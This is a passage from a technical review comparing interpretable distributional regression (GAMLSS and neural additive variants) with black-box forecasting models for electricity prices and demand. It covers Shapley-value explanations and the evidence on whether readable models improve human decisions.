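A fair test gives both models the same inputs, training data and choice of distributions, tunes them with similar effort, and averages forecasts for both or neither. By these standards, Narajewski's is the fairest test of hidden layers in electricity markets. His result is more convincing because he had helped to develop the distributional network and still found the GAMLSS more accurate. In weather forecasting, Lakatos's study matches the models most closely. Chęć and colleagues matched the inputs but not the tuning. Marcjasz and colleagues and Lipiecki and Weron used strong benchmarks, but neither study included a GAMLSS, so their results are only suggestive on this question.

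In their review, Doohan and colleagues found that differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation in results, depending on the measure of accuracy, after allowing for the size of the dataset, the number of covariates, the complexity of the network, the field and the year. The rest came from differences within papers. Whatever set the papers apart, such as how carefully the researchers prepared the data and tuned each model, therefore influenced the results more than the remaining differences between datasets in the same paper. Few papers give enough detail to check this, and the size of the dataset, the number of covariates and the complexity of the network were all available for only 21% of the datasets.

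No published study compares a well-specified GAMLSS with TabPFN on electricity prices. Lipiecki and Weron's data are public, so the test would be easy to set up. The GAMLSS would need Johnson's SU distribution, a LASSO in every equation and the same inputs as the neural networks. Its forecasts would also need to be averaged over several training windows, because the networks' forecasts are averages too. A second version with interactions between residual load and fuel costs would show how much of TabPFN's advantage comes from relationships that a person could have specified by hand.

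## Can a black-box forecast be made as readable?

There are two ways to make a neural network or a set of boosted trees easier to read. The first is to train the model as usual and explain its forecasts afterwards, most often with Shapley values. The second is to restrict the network from the start so that a person can plot the effect of each covariate. These restricted networks closely resemble a GAMLSS and share many of its difficulties.

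### Dividing a forecast among the covariates

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had cooperated. In forecasting, the players are the covariates, and the proceeds are the difference between today's forecast and a baseline forecast. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the covariates in the set $S$ have today's values and the others have their baseline values. With $n$ covariates, the Shapley value of covariate $j$ is

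$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

A covariate's Shapley value is its average effect on the forecast over all the orders in which one could switch the covariates from their baseline values to today's. The covariates' Shapley values add up to the difference between the baseline forecast and today's forecast.

The one-neuron network from the invented market is small enough to explain by hand. For residual load $r$ and gas price $g$, it sets $h = \max(0,\; 0.1r + 0.05g - 6)$, $\mu = 40 + 20h$ and $\log\sigma = 2 + 0.3h$. Suppose the baseline is a windy night with a residual load of 10 gigawatts and a gas price of £40, which gives a mean of £40. Today the load is 50 gigawatts and gas costs £80, which gives a mean of £100. Changing the load to today's value first raises the mean by £20, and then changing the gas price adds £40. In the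 other order, the gas price adds nothing, because the neuron stays at zero, and the load then adds £60. The Shapley value of the load is therefore £40, the average of £20 and £60, and the gas price's is £20, the average of £40 and zero.

| Output | Baseline | Today | Due to load | Due to gas price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | £40.00 | £100.00 | £40.00 | £20.00 |
| Standard deviation | £7.40 | £18.20 | £6.70 | £4.10 |
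| 5% quantile | £27.80 | £70.10 | £29.00 | £13.30 |
| 95% quantile | £52.20 | £129.90 | £51.00 | £26.70 |

Each output needs its own explanation. If public holidays affected only the spread, their Shapley value would be zero for the mean and positive for the standard deviation. For a normal distribution, an input's Shapley value for the 95% quantile is its value for the mean plus 1.645 times its value for the standard deviation (£40 + 1.645 × £6.70 = £51 for the load). Values for the quantiles of Johnson's SU distribution can't be calculated this way when its shape parameters vary. Marcjasz and colleagues trained a network with 227 inputs and 96 outputs, so a full explanation of one day's parameters would consist of 21,792 numbers.

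### Explaining boosted trees with XGBoostLSS

*XGBoostLSS* (März, 2019) applied this approach to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees that normally predicts only an average. XGBoost already uses the first and second derivatives of its loss function, as the GAMLSS algorithm does, so März could replace the loss with the log-likelihood of a chosen distribution. His method first trains a separate set of trees for each parameter, holding the other parameters constant. It then updates each parameter using the latest estimates of the others, until the likelihood stops improving. A later framework, *Distributional Gradient Boosting Machines* (2022), calculates the derivatives for all the parameters at once.

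März tested XGBoostLSS on 10,000 artificial observations, using 7,000 for training. The mean was always 10, but the variance was higher when a covariate $x$ was between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.7. Ten other covariates were noise. On the test data, the 90% intervals contained 89.3% of outcomes. The Shapley values for the variance were large for $x$ and close to zero for the noise covariates. A plot of the predicted variance against $x$ also showed the jumps in the right places. Explaining only the predicted mean would not have revealed the effect of $x$, because the true mean was constant.

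He also modelled the rent per square metre of 2,053 flats in Munich. The year of construction and the floor area had the largest Shapley values for both the mean and the variance. Newer flats had higher average rents per square metre, while the variance fell with the year of construction until about 1980 and then rose. People look for findings like these in a GAMLSS. But März got the direction of each effect from separate plots, because the usual summary of Shapley values averages their absolute sizes, which removes the sign.

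### Where explanations go wrong

An explanation depends on the baseline. If the one-neuron example starts from a residual load of 30 gigawatts instead of 10, the baseline forecast still has a mean of £40 and a standard deviation of £7.40, but the explanation now attributes £30 each to the load and the gas price, instead of £40 and £20. Both answers are valid because they compare today with different nights. Software often averages over many past days instead of using one, which makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary but harder to notice. GAMLSS explanations also depend on the baseline, but the model's equations do not.

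Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Avanzi, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Refinement Network*, warn that methods such as Shapley values often assume that covariates are independent, which can make their explanations misleading. To explain a price forecast, for example, the software might combine today's strong wind at 18:00 with a calm baseline at 18:15. No such day appears in the training data, so the network's output for it is close to arbitrary but still counts towards the explanation. The alternative, filling in the missing covariates with values that are plausible given the known ones, can give credit to covariates that the model ignores. If two covariates are identical and the model uses only the first, each gets half the credit.

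Finally, an explanation can add up correctly without describing how the model works. In the first example, the gas price has a Shapley value of £20, so a trader might expect a mean of £80 if gas were still cheap, but the network forecasts £60 for that case. The load and the gas price matter mostly in combination, and Shapley values divide the joint effect between them. An additive model with no interaction could have the same Shapley values for this forecast.

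The explanation is also often approximate. With 227 inputs, there are $2^{227}$ sets of inputs to evaluate. Exact shortcuts exist for trees, but for most networks the software has to estimate. *EVINAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach, which is to perturb the inputs and fit a simple local model to the changes in the output. A person then reads the coefficients of this local model, which may not match the network.

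### A small network for each covariate

A neural additive model needs no separate explanation, because it gives each covariate its own small network and adds up the outputs. A plot of one network's output against its covariate shows exactly what that covariate contributes. In 2024 Anton Thielmann and colleagues extended this from averages to distributions with neural additive models for location, scale and shape (NAMLSS). The equation for each parameter is the same as in a GAMLSS, except that each curve comes from a small network instead of a spline. Each parameter can have its own set of networks, or one network per covariate can produce the curves for all the parameters.

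Schleibaum and colleagues compared NAMLSS with three other additive networks on 24 regression datasets, including house prices, wine ratings and the strength of ocean waves. An ordinary neural additive model (NAM) predicts only the mean, and an ensemble of NAMs measures uncertainty by how much its members disagree. Their own model, EviNAM, also estimates the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. The table shows each model's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

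| Model | Log score | CRPS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAMLSS | 1.17 | 1.29 | 2.33 |
| EviNAM | 2.38 | 1.92 | 2.83 |
| NAM | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.54 |
| Ensemble of NAMs | 3.75 | 3.92 | 2.29 |

The models' point forecasts are about equally good, so the advantage of NAMLSS comes from its estimates of the spread, but two of its rivals were weak at estimating this. The ordinary NAM seems to have used a standard deviation of 1 for every forecast. On the wave data its mean absolute error was 0.00 but its CRPS was 0.23, which is what a standard normal forecast scores when the outcome is at its centre. The ensemble measures spread by the disagreement among its members, which leaves out the randomness of the outcomes themselves. EviNAM is the only serious competitor in the table, which includes neither an ordinary black-box network nor a GAMLSS with splines.

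NAMLSS could also be badly overconfident. On Brazilian house prices, its CRPS was a respectable 0.09, but its average log score was 33, compared with 1.14 for the NAM. A few prices must have fallen far outside the distributions NAMLSS predicted for them.

### Sharing the curves to cut the cost

Electricity prices need many more networks. With 147 covariates, 24 hours and four parameters per hour, a NAMLSS with a separate network for every curve would have 14,112 of them. Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino (2024), in *NBMLSS*, solved this problem with a neural basis model, in which all the covariates share one network. The network turns any single input value into a set of basis functions $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which play the same role as the humps of a B-spline, except that training determines their shapes. Each covariate $i$ combines them into its own curve, and each parameter $p$ in each hour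 $h$ adds up the curves with its own weights:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, z_k(x_i), \qquad g_p(\theta_h^p) = \beta_h^p + \sum_i v_{hi}^p\, f_i(x_i).$$

If the shared network has two layers of 64 units, the whole model has about 28,000 weights. An ordinary distributional network with two layers of 640 units would have more than 560,000.

The saving makes NBMLSS less flexible than GAMLSS. NBMLSS has only one curve for each covariate, which it can stretch, shrink or turn upside down for each hour and parameter. It therefore cannot give temperature a rising curve in the location equation and a U-shaped one in the scale equation, as a GAMLSS can.

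Brusaferri and colleagues tested NBMLSS on day-ahead prices in Belgium, Germany, Spain and the Stockholm area. The inputs were forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, prices from one, two and seven days earlier, and the calendar. They trained the models on data from 2019 onwards, updated them weekly, and tested them on two separate years, starting in July 2022 and October 2023. Both NBMLSS and the ordinary network predicted Johnson's SU distributions, and each forecast averaged the quantiles of five training runs. The table shows the average pinball loss in euros per megawatt-hour.

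| Market | Network, first year | NBMLSS, first year | Network, second year | NBMLSS, second year | NBMLSS with fewer inputs, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 9.54 | 9.28 | 4.85 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Germany | 9.22 | 8.83 | 3.81 | 3.73 | 3.92 |
| Spain | 6.04 | 5.97 | 4.25 | 4.14 | 4.43 |
| Stockholm | 12.26 | 12.00 | 4.15 | 4.04 | 4.26 |

With all 147 inputs, NBMLSS had a lower loss than the ordinary network in all eight comparisons, by 1% to 4%. The network evidently could not reliably learn much from interactions between covariates here. The result depends partly on how the models scaled their data. For the results in the table, both models rescaled each day's inputs by their own average and spread, then converted the forecast back. With a fixed scaling, NBMLSS had the lower loss in only four of the eight comparisons.

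Daily rescaling also makes the curves harder to interpret. If the model multiplies its output by the spread of recent prices, the same point on the wind curve could mean €5 in a calm week and €20 in a volatile one. The effects are additive on the rescaled data but not in euros.

### What the curves showed

Brusaferri and colleagues plotted the curves for Germany from three training runs, which gave similar price forecasts but different curves. For the price at 08:00, each run divided the effect of wind differently between the wind forecasts for 08:00 and 09:00, which are nearly interchangeable. Anyone who had trained the model once and published the plots would have described one of these divisions as the effect of wind.

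They then let each hour use only its own forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, along with the calendar and past prices. This made the curves for those forecasts more consistent between runs, and the results were plausible. Demand had a steeper effect on the location at peak times than in the early morning or late evening. More wind and solar power lowered the location, and solar power had almost no effect in hours with little sunlight. Higher demand also lowered the skewness parameter. In the original version of Johnson's SU distribution, which they use, this means a longer upper tail when demand is high, as expected if the supply curve gets steeper. The curves for past prices, which they did not restrict, still varied between runs.

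The restriction raised the pinball loss by 4% to 7% (last column of the table). The more readable NBMLSS was therefore 3% to 4% less accurate than the ordinary network in three of the four markets, and about equal in Belgium. The full NBMLSS appeared to be no less accurate than the ordinary network, but its curves were not stable enough to trust.

### Plotting effects on quantiles

In a follow-up study, *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models*, Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino (2025) dropped the distribution family and predicted 99 percentiles for each hour directly. Each percentile is a weighted sum of the covariates' curves, with no link function. A person can therefore plot the effect of wind on the 95% quantile without working it out from up to four equations.

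A whole day's forecast has 2,376 percentiles, so connecting them to 147 covariates takes 349,272 weights. Brusaferri and colleagues replaced this table of weights with the product of two narrower ones, $AB^{\top}$, each with 16 columns. This reduces the number of weights to 40,368 and forces similar percentiles to follow similar patterns.

| Model | Germany, pinball loss | Germany, coverage of 50% interval | Belgium, pinball loss | Belgium, coverage of 50% interval |
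|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBMLSS | 3.73 | 54% | 4.64 | 49% |
| Quantile basis model | 3.79 | 52% | 4.65 | 47% |
| Distributional network | 3.81 | 54% | 4.85 | 49% |
| Quantile network | 3.86 | 41% | 4.86 | 41% |

The quantile basis model was almost as accurate as NBMLSS. It was also much better calibrated than an ordinary network that predicted the same percentiles, perhaps because its simpler structure left less room to overfit. Unlike NBMLSS, it did not predict implausibly long tails when prices were near or below zero. Its curves for the 5% and 95% quantiles were similar across five training runs when each hour again used only its own demand, wind and solar forecasts. One disadvantage is that its quantiles can cross. Sorting them afterwards fixes this, but the curves then no longer describe the final forecast exactly.

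### Trees and pairs of covariates

NODE-GAMLSS (De, Thielmann and Säfken, 2024) builds its curves from decision trees instead of ordinary neurons. Each tree applies the same split to every observation at a given depth, so a tree of depth three has three splits and eight possible outputs (*NODE-GAM*, 2021). The splits are gradual, so the software can train all the trees together, like the weights of a network. Trees in later layers can also build on the outputs of earlier ones. To keep the effects readable, each tree may use only one covariate or one pair. Trees suit effects with sudden jumps, such as the drop in risk that the spline blurred in Chang and colleagues' intensive care data.

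De and colleagues report that *Node-GAMLSS* gave more accurate quantiles than other interpretable distributional models on simulated and real data. They did not set out to compare it with black boxes. The software draws a separate set of plots for each parameter and supports nine distributions, including the normal and Student's t. The lack of Johnson's SU limits its use for electricity prices.

Modelling pairs of covariates can recover some of the interactions that additive models leave out. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes a version of NAMLSS with a small network for each covariate and each pair. A person can read a pair's effect from a coloured map, such as one showing the price at each combination of residual load and gas price. But 147 covariates form 10,731 pairs, so someone has to choose which to include, as with interaction terms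 in a GAMLSS.

### Adding a network to readable equations

Semi-structured distributional regression keeps the readable terms and adds a deep network for whatever they miss. In matrix form, the predictor for one parameter is

$$\eta = X\beta + U\gamma,$$

where $X$ contains the covariates or their spline basis functions, $U$ contains the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are coefficients. The network can also take inputs that do not fit into an equation, such as satellite images.

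However, a flexible network can also learn the effects that the readable coefficients are meant to describe. If the true effect of residual load is £1.50 per gigawatt, the coefficient could be 1.5 with the network contributing nothing, or 0.5 with the network adding the other £1. Both versions give identical forecasts, so the data can't be used to choose between them, and the coefficient can't be read as the effect of residual load.

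Orthogonalisation solves this by removing from the network's output everything that the readable terms could have expressed:

$$\tilde U = (I - P)\,U, \qquad P = X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by $P$ gives the fitted values from a regression of the network's output on the readable terms, so $\tilde U$ contains the residuals. The table shows this for one neuron in four hours, with a constant and a straight-line effect of residual load as the readable terms.

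| Residual load | Neuron's output | Straight-line part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 GW | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 40 GW | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 GW | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the fitted mean was $0.5r$ plus 20 times the neuron's output. The straight-line part of that output rises by 0.1 per gigawatt, which adds £2 per gigawatt to the mean. Orthogonalisation moves that £2 to the readable coefficient, raising it from 0.5 to 2.5, and leaves the network with only the curvature, without changing the four forecasts.

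The coefficient is now well defined, but only by convention. If the gas price is an input only to the network, and gas tends to be expensive when load is high, the load coefficient also includes the part of the gas effect that rises with load. The network's remaining contribution is still a black box, so the readable terms are a good guide to the forecasts only if that contribution is small.

The Distributional Refinement Network, which Avanzi and colleagues designed for insurance claims, adjusts a finished forecast instead of a predictor. It starts with a simple baseline model and divides the range of outcomes into intervals. If the baseline gives interval $k$ a probability $b_k$ and the network's output is $l_k$, the new probability is proportional to $b_k e^{l_k}$. Suppose the baseline gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% to low, medium and high prices. If the network doubles the weight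 of high prices and leaves the other weights unchanged, the new probabilities are 17%, 50% and 33%. The baseline forecast doesn't change beyond the outermost intervals.

A penalty on the distance between the two distributions controls how far the network can depart from the baseline. As the penalty grows, the forecast approaches the baseline, so the user can choose how much readability to give up. Two further penalties keep the distribution smooth and its mean close to the baseline's. Large adjustments show where the baseline needs improving, although the user cannot see why the network made them. Avanzi and colleagues use a generalised linear model as the baseline because its mean is easy to interpret, but they note that a GAMLSS might forecast better.

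### How different are additive networks from GAMLSS?

An additive network and a GAMLSS have equations of the same form, so correlated covariates make their curves ambiguous in the same way. Both also need extra work to convert effects on parameters into effects on quantiles, unless the model predicts the quantiles directly.

Link functions are another shared difficulty. Schleibaum and colleagues argue that a non-linear link hides what each covariate contributes to a parameter. They apply the softplus function to each covariate's term before adding, so that a standard deviation becomes a sum of positive contributions. On five datasets, this was about as accurate as applying softplus to the total. The contributions are easy to add up, but no covariate can lower the total. This remedy is less necessary with a log link, because its effects can already be read as percentage changes.

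A LASSO and NBMLSS differ in sparsity. The LASSO can remove most of the covariates from an equation, whereas NBMLSS gives all 147 some weight in each of its 96 outputs. To get stable curves, Brusaferri and colleagues had to decide for themselves which inputs to remove, and they recommend that market experts supervise this choice. Developers could add a similar penalty to an additive network, but the data would still contain the near-duplicate covariates that make a LASSO's selection unreliable.

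GAMLSS curves look more stable than they are because they do not vary with random starting weights. If two wind forecasts are interchangeable as inputs, the curves are just as ambiguous as a network's. Retraining a network makes this ambiguity hard to miss, but a disadvantage is that forecasters usually average several runs for accuracy. The NBMLSS scores, for example, come from an average of five models, so no single set of curves describes that forecast.

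For a GAMLSS with splines and no LASSO, standard software draws a confidence band around each curve. NAMLSS has no equivalent, so a person cannot tell whether a bend in a curve reflects the data or chance. EviNAM is an attempt to fill this gap by predicting a distribution over possible means and variances, which is wider where there is little evidence. In tests on artificial data, its uncertainty grew outside the range of the training data, as it should. However, Schleibaum and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this type of model does not measure such uncertainty well. A GAMLSS with a LASSO has little advantage here, because it does not normally come with standard errors either.

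## Does a readable model lead to better decisions?

Being able to read a model is useful only if it helps someone make better decisions. Researchers disagree about whether that benefit would justify a loss of accuracy, and few have tested whether readable models provide it.

### Should people trust a model they cannot read?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions should rely on readable models. She mainly criticises post-hoc explanations. Such an explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because it could then replace the black box. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, a reader cannot tell whether a given case is one of the exceptions.

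Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to explain COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model could reproduce the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

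Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful covariates. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse.

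This evidence applies only partly to electricity prices. TabPFN-3 forecast them more accurately than distributional neural networks did, and nobody has shown that a readable model can match it. Rudin also notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and a GAMLSS with hundreds of terms clearly exceeds that limit. Even her warning about typing errors applies to long readable models, because the risk comes from the number of inputs, whether or not anyone can read the formula. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one error.

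The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, took the opposite view in a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He argued that coefficients describe the model, and reveal something about the world only if the model imitates the world well. Accuracy on new data is the best available check of that. Narajewski's GAMLSS with a normal distribution, for example, has a readable scale equation, but its intervals were far too narrow, so it would have misled anyone who used it to learn how uncertain German imbalance prices were.

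But accuracy is not a sufficient guide either. The pneumonia model described earlier predicted well but would have been dangerous to use for treatment decisions. Breiman himself stressed that very different models often predict equally well, in which case accuracy cannot show which one describes the world correctly.

People can also trust a forecast because of its record, without reading the model or explaining its output. A forecaster can test calibration on past data, monitor it daily, and switch to a simpler model if it deteriorates. This works well for the middle of the distribution, where evidence builds up quickly, but badly for the tails. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 99% quantile for the price at six o'clock each evening, and prices exceed it 2% of the time instead of 1%. A test at the 5% level would need eight exceedances in a year to detect the problem, and the chance of seeing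 that many is only about 45%. Past performance is also a poor guide when a market's rules have just changed.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all of them extensively, which took 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This does not mean that readable models are always as accurate. The additive models they studied predict an average or a class, so the study does not test calibration or the tails of a forecast distribution.

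Black-box methods have also improved. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets in about 25 million runs, and found that neural networks and foundation models matched or outperformed boosted trees. Its datasets have independent rows, unlike a series of electricity prices. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reasonably summarises additive models as still competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends mainly on complicated interactions.

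*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older result by David Hand, who showed that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Similarly, in the German day-ahead results for 2019 and 2020, the best daily refitted GAMLSS achieved 95% of the best neural networks' improvement in CRPS over the naive forecast. Whether the remaining 5% matters depends on the decision. For the German battery described earlier, a 24% lower CRPS raised profit by only 3%.

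*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity in steps, measuring the gain each time. The forecaster then knows how much accuracy is lost by using the readable model, which they could not learn from a comparison on other people's data.

### Ordering groceries

Few studies measure a GAMLSS by the cost of the decisions it supports. In *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery*, Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues (2018) did so with a German online grocer, which had to decide how many tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and packs of minced meat to stock each day. Unsold stock was wasted at the end of the day, and customers who found an item missing might abandon the whole order.

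If each leftover unit costs $h$ and each missing unit costs $b$, the cheapest stock level is a quantile of the demand distribution $F$:

$$q^* = F^{-1}\left(\frac{b}{b+h}\right).$$

The grocer aimed to meet demand on 97% of days. If a leftover unit costs €1, this target implies that each unit of unmet demand costs about €32. The total cost is then 33.3 times the pinball loss at the 97% quantile, so ranking models by cost gives the same order as ranking them by that loss.

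Ulrich and colleagues trained each model on 12 months of data, forecast the next month, and repeated this for a year. All the models used the same 12 covariates, including price, past demand and orders customers had already placed. For every product, a GAMLSS led to the lowest costs, up to 25% below those of a linear regression with constant variance.

The design of the comparison favours GAMLSS in two ways. First, Ulrich and colleagues tried GAMLSS with five distributions. The best one differed between products, and they identified it from costs in the test period, which a grocer could not have known in advance. Quantile regression and quantile regression forests, which predict the 97% quantile directly, were each tried only once and still did very well. Second, the ordinary random forests did much worse, but they predicted only the average, and Ulrich and colleagues added a spread that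 was either the same every day or determined entirely by the average. The study included no neural networks or boosted trees.

The Poisson GAMLSS was the easiest model to read because it had a single equation, but it performed poorly. For grapes, it was one of four models that missed the 97% target by up to 17 percentage points, while all the others came within 6. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so an expected demand of 200 packs gives a standard deviation of 14 and a recommended stock of 227 packs. If the true standard deviation is 32, a grocer with that stock will run out about one day in five.

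Ulrich and colleagues see readability as a further advantage of GAMLSS because planners who know ordinary regression can understand the forecast and adjust it in exceptional circumstances, but they did not test this.

### Do planners improve the forecasts they adjust?

Most organisations let staff adjust their sales forecasts, so there is plenty of evidence on whether adjustments improve accuracy. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, particularly when the reduction was large. Fildes and colleagues found little sign that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

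A readable model might help planners make better decisions, because they can see what the forecast already includes. A planner who knows about tomorrow's promotion should raise the forecast only if the model has not already done so. A list of covariates would show whether the model includes promotions, but the planner needs the equation to see how much promotions add to the forecast.

Feddersen (2024) studied a closely related question in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. He asked online workers to adjust forecasts of Walmart sales using one of three programs. The first showed only the forecast. The second also split it into a trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of events, which add up like the terms in a GAMLSS location equation. The third let people change each component.

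Seeing the components reduced harmful adjustments and made adjustments less erratic. Being able to change the components had the opposite effect and led to the worst adjustments. Participants were most satisfied with the program that showed only the forecast. Some seem to have found the components overwhelming, so professional planners with training might do better. For a GAMLSS, the results suggest showing people the terms without letting them edit the coefficients.

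In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied professional planners, using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners responded mainly to how well a system performed, and adjusted its forecasts less as it improved. But they reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, which gives methods with familiar names a practical advantage. The study did not vary how readable the models were, so it provides no evidence about the effect of readability.

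### Do people notice when a model is wrong?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model improves decisions by asking 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two covariates or eight, but the predictions were practically identical, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

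Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-covariate model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-covariate model as a black box. Participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last flats in the test were chosen because the model would misprice them. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The table shows whether seeing the coefficients affected how well people corrected that price.

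| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Model with two covariates only | Smaller corrections |
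| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the coefficients distracted people from the flat. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also made the largest errors in estimating ordinary flats. A GAMLSS with several equations would give people even more to look at. The remedies in the last rows do not require a readable model. Whatever method produced the price forecast, software can warn a trader that tomorrow's wind forecast is outside the range of the training data.

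However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the traps by reading the model's coefficients, where they saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this flaw would have been harder to spot in a black box. Readability helped the analysts looking for faults, even though it hindered members of the public using the model. The experiments cover only one linear model and one task, and none of the participants had professional training for it.

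Explanations of black boxes have had mixed results too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice, even when it was wrong, and did not improve their decisions. In *XForecast* (2024), people drew forecasts of time series with and without written explanations. Helpful explanations improved their accuracy by 5%, while unhelpful ones reduced it by 11%.

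*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment on house prices. The experiment tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict another price. Explanations that gave a range improved people's understanding of the model and their willingness to rely on it, compared with no explanation. Those that gave a single value produced no significant improvement.

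No experiment seems to have given electricity traders or grid operators the same forecast from a readable and an opaque model and compared their decisions. *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* (Viebahn et al., 2025) is the closest study of operators. It evaluated GridOptions, a tool that helps control-room staff relieve overloaded power lines. All of the tool's users took part and rated it highly on almost every measure, but the study had no second version to compare it with. Tirupati and Fu (2025), who work for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, called explainable AI essential to grid operations in the title of a conference talk. This shows that operators want explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations improve their decisions.

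### What different uses require

Nobody has time to read an explanation before an automated trading program submits an order. The program's owner needs a forecast that is accurate at the quantiles used to set the order's price limits, and automatic checks on the program's output. The GAMLSS for Spanish prices had readable equations, yet one of its forecasts was about €64,000 too high. A simple comparison with the market's price limits would have been a better safeguard than readable equations.

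After a loss, the owner will want to know whether the model was bad or the loss was bad luck. The predicted distribution can help answer this without any equations. If the forecasts were calibrated, one price above the 98% quantile in a month of daily trades would be unremarkable, but three would happen only about 2% of the time.

Reserve planning depends on the far tail, where there are too few events to test calibration directly, so an operator has to judge whether the model's assumptions are sensible. With Browell and Fasiolo's model, an engineer can see how wind and sunshine widen the tail, and can object if the effect looks wrong. A neural network with the same family of distributions would have the same tail formula, but the engineer could not tell from its weights how the width responds to the weather. The engineer would have to vary the weather inputs and plot the predicted width,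 and the response might differ under other conditions.

The operator also has to justify buying more reserve today than yesterday, which requires comparing the two days in megawatts. A list of coefficients does not provide that comparison. For a GAMLSS, the software can produce it by replacing yesterday's covariates with today's, one group at a time, although each group's contribution may depend on the order of replacement. The same procedure works for a black box, with the drawbacks of Shapley values described earlier.

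Auditors need to reproduce a past forecast and confirm that it used only permitted information available at the time. Neither task strictly requires a readable model. A firm can store a neural network's inputs, software and fitted weights, and rerun it. An equation makes it easier to check how the model used an input, which ProPublica could not determine for COMPAS. However, a covariate left out of the equation can still have an indirect influence, since a LASSO can drop it and pick up its effect through others. Where the law requires an explanation, an approximate one may not be enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites the EU's AI Act and data protection law as reasons for the growing demand for models that are transparent by design.

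Readability probably helps most when someone has to find a fault after the market changes. In the invented market, the mean price is $10 + 1.5r$, where $r$ is residual load. If gas becomes more expensive and the true mean rises to $10 + 2.1r$, the forecasts will be £12 too low at 20 gigawatts and £30 too low at 50. An analyst can discover this pattern by plotting the errors against residual load, which is just as easy with a black box. An error that grows with load suggests that the cost of generation has risen, because a new tax on every megawatt-hour would have raised prices by about the same amount at every load.

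The models differ in how easily an analyst can repair them. If a model learns from two years of data and treats all days equally, only 4% of its data will come from the new market a month after the change, so daily refitting will hardly help at first. With a GAMLSS, the analyst can immediately change the coefficient for residual load from 1.5 to 2.1 and work out exactly how every forecast will change. A neural network has no single weight for residual load. The analyst can add a correction to its output or retrain it on recent data, but retraining may also change how it responds to wind, holidays and other inputs.
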